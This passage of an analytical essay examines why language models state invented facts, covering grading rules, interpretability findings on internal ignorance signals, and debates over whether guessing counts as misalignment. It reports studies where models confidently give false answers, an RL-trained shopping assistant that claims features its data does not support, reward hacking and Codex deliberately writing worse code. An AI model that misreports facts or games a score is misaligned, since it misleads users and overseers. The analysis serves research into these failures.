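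When a prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has to infer the stakes from the context. Wu and colleagues give the example of a patient whose other illnesses make a wrong treatment more dangerous. A doctor would recognize this from the patient's notes without being given a number, but none of the experiments with numerical penalties tests whether a model can do the same. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests with a different hidden penalty for each situation could measure this skill, but somebody would first have to assign a number to each kind of harm.

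A model might also learn to be careful only when a prompt tells it to. If every benchmark stated its grading rule, none would measure what a model does when the prompt states no rule. Making a model cautious by default would then neither lower nor raise its scores. GPT-5-mini is the best answer to this worry, because it often abstained on plain questions and guessed when told to. Developers can therefore build a model that is cautious by default, and an open rubric would stop GPT-5-mini from ranking below o4-mini. Rewarding that default would still require some tests that penalize errors without announcing the penalty.

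People may also dislike a chatbot that keeps saying "I don't know", a concern Wei Xing raised in September 2025 in *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for the public. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, companies competing for customers similarly have little reason to adopt a scoring method that draws attention to their products' flaws.

The commercial objection that users may prefer a confident guess is more serious the more often a model would need to abstain. An abstention rate of 63% would ruin most products, but SimpleQA consists of obscure questions, and people mostly ask easier ones. A developer could also set a low confidence threshold for casual use. Still, the experiments with stated penalties measured scores, not whether users would tolerate abstentions, so they provide no evidence against the objection. If users do prefer a confident guess, changing the leaderboards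 will remove only one of the reasons for building models that guess.

Checking answers costs money too. The consistency check needs two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply needs only one answer. The four-model experiment cost $2,778.56, or roughly 3 cents for each question under each version of the prompt, including grading. That is trivial for a question about an elevator's weight limit but expensive for a free chatbot. This expense comes from the check, since open rubrics add only a sentence or two to the prompt. Kalai and colleagues chose this check because it was simple, and they note that other methods are cheaper or work better.

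The hardest objection to answer is that many replies don't fit the categories of right, wrong or withheld. Asked for Kalai's birthday, a model might say "sometime in autumn", which is true and more useful than no answer, but a grader that accepts only a date would give it no credit. A model can also ask what the user meant or leave out a doubtful detail. Kalai and colleagues admit that their three categories are a "false trichotomy" but reply that this at least improves on the false dichotomy of right and wrong. Their behavioral calibration allows for vaguer answers, since the model should give the most useful reply it can with the required confidence. A benchmark that rewarded this would need an answer key that gives some credit for "autumn" and more for the exact date.

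Longer texts make the problem worse. If each of the 50 statements in a biography has an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. If a single falsehood makes the whole text an error, a model with a confidence threshold of 50% should refuse to write the biography, even though on average 49 of the 50 statements would be correct. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the errors in such texts instead. A stated penalty would then have to apply to each statement, and the model should leave out doubtful ones.

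## Measurements inside the model of whether it registers ignorance

When a chatbot invents a birthday, its reply doesn't show whether anything inside the model marked the date as doubtful. If the model has a usable internal signal that it doesn't know and answers anyway, new training or a small added rule could make it say "I don't know" when that signal appears. Without such a signal, a penalty for wrong answers can only make the model answer less often, whether or not it knows the answer.

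Researchers look for signs of ignorance in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers raise or lower certain activations while the model runs and see whether its answer changes.

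Many of these studies measure success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If we pick at random one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the first a higher score. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

### Predicting which questions a model can answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models at Anthropic to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the predictions of the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864.

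The predictions also rose when the prompt included relevant information. The model predicted an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the prediction increased to 78%, although they had not trained the model on questions with articles attached.

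The skill carried over only partly to other tasks. A model trained on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but between 0.61 and 0.69 for story completion, programming and mathematical word problems. Its stated probabilities were often badly calibrated on these tasks, and mostly too low.

A good prediction may also reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this model has learned. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% to 48% on questions that only it got right, and about 41% on questions that only the other got right. This small difference shows some self-knowledge, but not much.

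The researchers adjusted the whole model during this training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its own success but doesn't show that an ordinary model already does. They also tested models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. These looked miscalibrated, but on several tests the researchers could largely correct this by changing the temperature, a single number that controls how extreme all of a model's probabilities are. Post-training had distorted those models' probabilities without destroying the information in them. The same may be true of GPT-4, whose calibration also got worse after reinforcement learning.

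### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic team (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, comes to say that it doesn't know. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognizable concept, and traced which features influence which others. They then tested the resulting diagrams by intervening in the original model.

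One of their examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognize. When they gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a user's question to an assistant, it apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

In the diagram for the second case, the question-and-answer format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

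The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The circuit can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it responded that it could not confidently name one. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features in the Karpathy case, the model eventually refused to name a paper.

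If this explanation is right, recognizing Karpathy's name weakened Haiku's signal of doubt about his papers, so there was no strong signal to override. The model does have a signal, but it tracks familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer, because knowing who someone is doesn't mean knowing what they wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successful ones. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and other interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

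Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for unknown names. One was active for a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", and for "Michael Joordan" but not "Michael Jordan".

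They found these features in the base model, then tested them in the assistant built from it. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter assistant refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. So the base model could already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to have connected that distinction to refusal. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encouraged refusals, so the connection may well have come from examples rather than a reward.

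The amplification was drastic, however, adding a vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector at that point. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in a Llama model.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted errors when the model did not refuse. The best one, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. To respond to a penalty for wrong answers, a model would need some sign of doubt in cases where it answers anyway. This feature comes closer to that than the other findings here, but it would miss many errors.

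"I don't know" features can also be active when a model knows the answer. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model that was asked for the square root of 27 while playing a preschool student. The role increased the activity of its "I don't know" features, and the model suggested playing with blocks instead of answering. Without the role, it gave the correct answer.

### The commit-abstain circuit

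In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten assistant models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined the commit-abstain margin as

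margin = score of the best token that begins an answer − score of the best token that begins an abstention

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. A positive margin means the model scores answering higher than not answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered.

The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. On average, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81.1% of the time (an AUROC of 0.811). Yet the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call this "unsupported commitment" and consider it a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the model contains a sign that the question has no answer but answers anyway.

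The paper's full results also show the opposite error, which was just as common. These are averages over the ten models:

| Dataset | Why some questions have no answer | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, as with unsolved problems or future events | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The accompanying passage doesn't support an answer | 39% | 22% |
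| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 27% | 29% |

An imperfect signal would produce errors like these even if the model used it well. If the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions followed bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.811, the threshold that makes the two error rates equal would still leave each at about 27%. The averages therefore don't show a general lean toward guessing, though some individual models do lean one way or the other. Gemma 3 4B leaned toward guessing, answering 41% of the unanswerable questions and abstaining on 25% of the answerable ones. Qwen 3.5 9B leaned toward abstaining, with rates of 11% and 45%.

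### Early commitment and late correction

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into contributions from individual components. To find the components that mattered, they gave each candidate a dial that could turn its output down. They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the dials up and, in a separate run, all of them down. The components whose dials resisted being pushed made up the circuit, which contained 2% to 12% of a model's components (median 5.2%).

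The running total leans toward answering for about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model correctly abstains. On those questions, it then drops sharply. When the model answers an unanswerable question, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then falls too little to change the decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an early build-up of commitment followed by a late correction that is often too weak.

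Their interventions support part of this account. When they tripled the output of the components they call commitment-promoting, needless abstentions fell from 32% to 21%, but answers to unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 42%. Tripling the abstention-promoting components had roughly the reverse effect. (The starting rates differ slightly from the averages in the table because these tests used only half of the questions.)

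When the researchers removed the commitment-promoting components, on average 32% of all decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3% changed the other way, although the removal should have made the model abstain more. One explanation is that they labeled components by whether each one raised the margin more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by which way it pushed overall. In a worked example in the paper, an "abstention-promoting" component pushes toward answering on every question, and pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. The components clearly affect the decision, but it is too simple to say that one group promotes answering and the other promotes abstaining.

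### What the added decision rule gains

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network using randomly chosen components outside the circuit brought almost no improvement on average, so the gain doesn't come just from adding a trained classifier. The circuit-based network also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two datasets it had not seen in training.

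This shows that the circuit contains information about answerability that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer. But most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which the rule reduced from 32% to 12.7%. If the test questions are split evenly between answerable and unanswerable, as they appear to be, the accuracy figures imply that hallucinated answers to unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%.

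The paper's two case studies also show that a reply to an "unanswerable" question can count as an error without resembling a hallucination such as an invented birthday. In one, Llama 3B is asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It replies that data sharing and patient engagement can. The dataset counts this as an error because the question is an open research problem. In the other, a passage about a Scottish election states that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replies, "Labour's key figures did not return." This also counts as an error, even though it corrects the question's false premise.

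Nguyen and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the hallucinations that Kalai and colleagues discuss. A stranger's birthday, for example, has a correct answer that the model happens not to have learned. The wording of a question about the future or a missing document, or the text around it, often shows that it can't be answered, but a question about an obscure person's birthday looks just like one about a celebrity's. A model could therefore be good at detecting unanswerable questions and still be poor at detecting when it hasn't learned an answer.

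### Errors that come with little or no warning

Some wrong answers look as certain as right ones. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate cases where a model lacks the answer from cases where it has the answer but still gets the question wrong. The second kind was common in every model and dataset they tested.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) examined how certain models are when they make this kind of error in a follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short preamble. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. Another describes two students taking a test, with the advice that it is better to guess than to leave a blank. Both preambles caused the models to get some questions wrong.

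The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In between 10% and 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold. The same questions produced these errors under both preambles far more often than chance would predict, so they aren't just noise.

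Post-training seemed to make the model more confident in its errors. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the assistant version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A probability threshold that worked for detecting the base model's errors would miss many of the assistant version's errors.

The percentages apply only to errors on questions that the model could answer, and the preambles were meant to provoke such errors, so they don't measure how common confident errors are in ordinary use. They also measure certainty only in the model's output, and activations can contain information that the output doesn't show. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes specifically to catch confident errors and did 1% to 5% better than existing general methods. The improvement is small, but it suggests that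 some of these errors can be detected in the model's activations.

*HACK* also reports that shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with correct answers reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had the knowledge, but by less than 8% when it didn't. If a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one, helping it give the right one would be better than teaching it to say "I don't know".

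Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer stronger evidence that models can make errors with no internal sign of them. They asked two open models to complete 12,293 statements based on the database Wikidata. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might guess "Portland" to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "Chicago" because its training text so often mentions the two together. That error comes from a real association, but one that doesn't answer the question.

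To separate errors based on learned associations with a person's name from errors without them, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. If this changed the prediction a lot, the model had been relying on what it had learned about the name. Inside Llama 3 8B, errors based on such associations looked much like correct recall, and methods for detecting hallucinations had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. For errors without an association, the AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.93.

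Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions where its error was not based on an association, but only 33% of those where an association had misled it. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true, and the Karpathy example fits that conclusion well.

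Errors based on associations made up about 16% of Llama's errors overall and almost 30% of its errors about well-known subjects. People probably ask chatbots about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so these errors may make up a larger share of errors in practice. Still, most errors in this experiment, including nearly all of those about obscure subjects, came with a detectable sign that the model was not recalling anything. Invented birthdays of obscure people belong in this group.

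### Whether the model can use what a researcher can read

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples which combination of activations predicts an error. The model may have no connection from that combination to the words "I don't know", just as a patient can't feel the blood pressure that a doctor measures. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues' decision rule combines the components in a way that the model does not.

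*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides the best evidence that models do use such signals. In one experiment, the researchers directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it was confident and over 25 on which it wasn't, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The change was at most 6% of the size of the model's own activations, much smaller than the amplification in the Gemma 2 experiment.

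The result was partly built into the test, though, because the researchers ranked questions by how much more probable the best answer was than the option to abstain. The difference they added therefore already contained some tendency to answer or abstain. The instructions also told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. Even with this encouragement, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The study shows that some models can act on their confidence when a prompt invites them to, but they may still ignore it when the prompt doesn't offer the option to abstain.

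### An experiment on what grading does to the signal

None of these studies shows that grading caused models to answer despite signs of doubt. Most examine finished models, and a few findings point to pretraining instead. The "unknown" features in Gemma 2 were present in its base model. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons whose activity predicts hallucination and traces them to pretraining. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to accept false premises, flatter users and follow harmful instructions, so they seem to be involved in going along with requests in general. A re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination and influence accuracy, but found that the particular neurons are not unique and that none appear across all three question sets.

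If a tendency exists before post-training, grading didn't create it, but grading could still have strengthened it or prevented later training from removing it. To find out, researchers would need to take measurements inside the model as part of a training experiment that varies only the reward. They could start by training one base model on text that includes the birthdays of some invented people but not others, so that they know which birthdays the model has never seen.

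Researchers would first teach the model to abstain some of the time, so that there are abstentions for the reward to score. They would then train copies of it with a binary reward and with a three-valued one. At regular intervals during training, they would measure how well a probe separates known birthdays from unknown ones, how often each copy abstains at a given level of internal doubt, and how much its abstention rate changes when they artificially raise that doubt.

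If the probe keeps working equally well in both copies, but the copy trained with the binary reward stops abstaining even when its internal doubt is high, the reward has broken the link between doubt and abstention. If the probe gets worse only in that copy, the reward has damaged the signal of doubt. If the starting model already answers despite high internal doubt and the binary reward doesn't change this, grading has left an existing fault in place. Training the binary-reward copy further with the three-valued reward would then show whether the link can be restored.

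Researchers have already run the reward half of this experiment. In some runs, binary rewards eliminated abstention. *KnowRL* (2025) also reports a run in which a model lost points for refusing. The model refused more often at first, because wrong answers also lost points, but later learned to guess. Repeating such runs with a probe attached would take fairly little compute and work, since the models are small and the researchers already have the training code.

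## Competence failure, reward-directed bias or specification flaw

OpenAI's researchers have classified invented facts in three different ways. The *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, lists inaccurate information under "execution errors", separately from "misaligned goals". The *Nature* paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, attributes invented facts to training objectives and evaluation incentives. A test that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2021 for the programming model Codex would count some invented facts as misalignment, because the model could have done what the user wanted and didn't. The classification matters because each one suggests a different repair.

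### Missing facts and missing doubts

The case for calling hallucination a competence failure starts from the fact that a model can't recall a birthday it has never seen. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* goes further than the pretraining bounds and tries to show that no increase in size will ever remove hallucination. One of its proofs uses the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a language model got only a finite number of cases wrong, someone could solve the halting problem by listing the right answers to those cases in a table and using the model for all the others. Since that is impossible, the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

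The proof allows the model only two replies, "stops" and "runs forever". If "I don't know" is also allowed, a program can avoid every error by running the code for an hour, then replying "stops" if the code has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. The paper's argument from storage also overlooks this third reply. A model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern, so it will lack some of them, but it doesn't have to give a false answer when asked about those.

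The competence reading therefore also requires that models be poor judges of what they know. The evidence for this is better. When a learned association misleads a model, as when it gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the error looks much like correct recall inside the model. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained to respect a stated confidence target still fell 38 points short of it in accuracy on obscure facts. All four commercial models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

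A pure competence failure can't explain why a model's willingness to answer changes so much while its knowledge stays the same. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered by default and 1.5% when prompted to guess, with no training in between. In the retraining experiments, copies of one model almost never abstained after training with a binary reward, but abstained on at least a third of the questions after training with a three-valued one.

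Part of the explanation may be that the three-valued reward taught these models to judge their own knowledge, a skill they lacked according to the competence reading. But that doesn't explain the copies trained with the binary reward, which abstained on some questions at first, then became more accurate and stopped abstaining. If the binary reward destroyed a skill they had, the reward would still be the cause of the failure.

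### What OpenAI asks for and what the score pays for

Calling hallucination a specification flaw requires evidence that developers want something other than what their tests reward. OpenAI provides some by ranking five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

One of the company's examples is the MD5 hash, a string of characters that a standard program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears on many web pages, so a model may give it from memory. If asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a program that computes hashes. Giving a made-up hash violates the guidelines even if the model introduces it with "I believe", and stating it flatly is worse.

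Binary grading gives 0 to all three lower outcomes and usually doesn't distinguish between the upper two. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

They also call OpenAI's ranking "vague". It places a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, which is true under any error penalty above 0. A penalty of 0.01 favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above about 1%, while a penalty of 99 requires 99% confidence.

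Hedged answers add more missing numbers. Suppose someone turned the five outcomes into these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Outcome | Illustrative score | Binary grading |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, hedging it earns 1.3p − 0.5 points on average, and stating it flatly earns 3p − 2. The best policy is to abstain when p is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 88%, and state the answer flatly above 88%. Other point values ranked in the same order would move these boundaries, and with some of them hedging would never be the best policy.

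OpenAI treats some abstentions as worse than others. If a user asks for the solution to a competition mathematics problem, OpenAI labels "This question is too hard for me" a violation, the same label it gives a confident wrong solution. A response that describes failed attempts and then admits defeat has only "minor issues". A benchmark that gave the same credit for every "I don't know" would therefore have its own specification flaw, because it would reward giving up early.

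The specification reading can't be the whole explanation, because models from different companies had hallucination rates between 4% and 59% while competing on much the same leaderboards. Developers also use other scores. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI uses to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts for each on average, so the totals reveal little about how models handle doubt. Still, OpenAI already scores its models on something closer than the leaderboards to what it says it wants.

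Developers' published guidelines may also not quite match what they want. If a company keeps a model that guesses because customers like confident answers, the score serves the company's interests well enough. "Flaw" would then be the wrong word for the score, because only the guidelines differ from what the company wants.

The contrast with "an inherent LLM deficiency" is stronger than the rest of the *Nature* paper supports. Kalai and colleagues trace miscounted letters to the way models represent text, and invented birthdays partly to gaps in the training data. Their claim holds for the decision to state a false date, which a different score could discourage, but not for the lack of knowledge behind that decision.

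Extending the specification reading to pretraining would make it defensible, because a model can predict text well without telling the truth, but the reading would then explain very little. In this broad sense, almost any mistake by a trained system counts as a specification flaw, because it reflects some gap between the system's objective and what its designers wanted.

### A habit of guessing and the pursuit of a score

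"Reward-directed" can describe a habit. Training made certain answers more probable because similar answers had earned points, and the model now produces them whether or not they are being graded. It need not be trying to gain anything, just as someone who says "Fine, thanks" to a doctor out of habit isn't.

The phrase can also mean, more strongly, that the model represents how its answer will score and selects the answer on that basis. Such a model would guess or abstain depending on whether its information suggested that guessing would improve its score.

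The retraining experiments establish the habit in small open models. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar tendency after training with a different reward. In their simulated marketplace, an assistant helps a shopper choose between three products. The shopper can see the prices and wants a particular feature, but only the assistant has information about features. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product's information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning for user satisfaction.

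| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before | Claimed it was present, after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Left out | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the model conveyed uncertainty 62.3% of the time before this training and only 9.7% afterward. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted" to reporting the truth than confused about it.

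This is strong evidence that the model is biased toward answers its information doesn't support. We can learn little from it about binary grading, though, because a shopper may be just as pleased by a false "yes" as by a true one, whereas a false answer earns no credit when graded against an answer key. The gap in the model's information was also unusually easy to detect, since the assistant was given the product data. By contrast, a question about a stranger's birthday contains no sign that the date is missing from the training text.

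To distinguish a habit of guessing from the pursuit of a score, researchers would have to change what a model is told about the scoring without giving it new rewards. They could train a model on questions that each name one of two graders. Grader A gives nothing for an abstention, and Grader B takes off points for errors, so the model should learn to guess for A and abstain for B when it is unsure. The researchers would then state in the prompt that A has adopted B's rule. A model that pursues its score should start abstaining for A at once, while a model with a habit should keep guessing for A until further training changes it. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to abstain, because a model that does so may only be following the instruction.

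Researchers could also search the model's activations for a representation of the expected score, raise or lower it, and see whether the model guesses more or less.

The experiments on guessing described so far don't show reward-directed bias in this stronger sense, and one gives some evidence against it. Wu and colleagues' models mostly kept answering GPQA questions when an answer could only lose points, although they almost always declined a bet with the same payoffs. That looks like a habit of answering questions. The result isn't decisive, because a model could in principle pursue the reward it learned about in training and ignore one described in a prompt. GPT-5-mini's switch to guessing isn't evidence of this bias either, since the prompt told it to guess. Larger commercial models may differ, and their developers would be best placed to run the test with two graders.

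Some authors call this pattern reward hacking, which usually means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists it among the effects of binary grading, and Naboulsi asks whether fake citations are a case of it. The term fits best when the falsehood itself earns the reward, for instance when a rater accepts an invented reference. With a reliable answer key, a false birthday earns nothing. The model earns points only for its occasional correct guesses, and correct answers are what the designers wanted. The false answers are a side effect that the score doesn't discourage.

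### Whether the model could have done better

Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), proposed a test that separates misalignment from incompetence. Their informal version calls a model misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what we want but "chooses" not to. Because it is unclear whether such models have intentions, they also give a version that researchers can check by experiment. Suppose that a model gives output B when the user would prefer output A. The model is misaligned if

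- it is capable of giving A instead, and
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as "capable" of something even if it doesn't do it in ordinary use, as long as a better prompt, a comparatively small amount of further training or a direct change to its internals can bring out the ability without adding a new one.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Codex by placing three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with model size. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment because Codex could write the better code. They also considered whether the buggy examples were too unfamiliar for the model to handle, which would be incompetence, but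 thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in public code.

For Kalai's birthday, output B is 3 July, one of the false dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave, and output A is "I don't know". Any chatbot can produce those words, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is harder, because the model needs some knowledge of what it knows to tell questions it can answer from questions where it should admit ignorance.

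If nothing inside the model indicates that it lacks the date, it can't distinguish this question from one about Einstein's birthday. In that case, the model is incompetent rather than misaligned by the Codex paper's informal definition.

Suppose instead that a probe can detect the model's ignorance, but that signal doesn't affect the model's reply. Whether the model counts as misaligned then depends on how much training it takes to connect the two. If a few hundred examples are enough, the ability to abstain was probably latent, and the model counts as misaligned even if it has never abstained before. If it takes long training on many thousands of questions, the training may have created the ability. The decision rule that Nguyen and colleagues trained is a borderline case, because one could argue either that it brought out an ability the model already had or that it supplied the missing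 connection.

A model that guesses until it is invited to abstain is the clearest case of misalignment. DeepSeek's chat model did this in the LessWrong check of Kalai's birthday, where a change of wording was enough to make it abstain. But the model might abstain on every question when invited to. If it also said it didn't know Einstein's birthday, its reply would show only that it follows hints, not that it can recognize its own ignorance.

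A model can be judged misaligned even if reward didn't cause its behavior. Codex had learned to predict code, and nobody had rewarded it for bugs. Chen and colleagues attribute its behavior to imitation, since confused code in the training text tends to be followed by more confused code. A model that invents birthdays because it imitates well-informed biographers could fail the test for misalignment in the same way, without any reward in its training.

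The test also depends on what the user wants, and sometimes the user wants a guess. Somebody stuck on a quiz question may prefer a 20% chance of being right to no answer, while somebody filling in an official form would not. OpenAI wants its models to guess in some situations but not others. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means the city in New York, and say so. If a user shows it a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, it should ask for the name instead of suggesting ibuprofen. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can't be overconfident when it is instructed to always make its best guess.

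A guess at a birthday can be what the user asked for. It becomes a hallucination when it is false and the model states it as fact. For many users, a better answer would be "possibly 3 July, but I'm guessing", and the model's mistake is leaving out the warning. This weakens the case for rewarding abstention alone and is a reason to score hedged answers separately.

### Bullshit, confabulation and intent

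The usual names for these errors carry assumptions about intent. "Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. It implies no intent, but it wrongly suggests that a chatbot has perceived something. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) report in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases found no consistent usage.

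Unlike "hallucination", "confabulation" doesn't suggest perception. It also doesn't imply intent to deceive, because people who confabulate don't realize they are doing it. The term fits a model with no sign of its own ignorance quite well, but it fits less well if the model has such a sign and abstains as soon as the prompt offers the option. Müller and colleagues also describe a confabulation detector that compares repeated answers, like the consistency check in *Nature*, so it would miss a falsehood that the model gives every time.

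In their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the term "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without regard for truth. In the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains that soft and hard bullshit differ in "intentions or lack thereof". Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. The three think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind and possibly the hard kind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature community site, questions whether Frankfurt's partly moral category suits a language model.

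Soft bullshit is a fair description of a base model's output, because pretraining rewards probable text whether or not it is true. The term describes guessing under a binary reward less well. That reward gives credit only for correct answers, and it made models more accurate in the retraining experiments. The best policy under it is to give the answer most likely to be true, so a model following that policy is hardly indifferent to truth. However, the reward gives a false answer the same score as an admission of ignorance. The marketplace assistant fits Frankfurt's idea of bullshit better, since its claims came to depend much less on the product data.

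Liang and colleagues measure this indifference with what they call the Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

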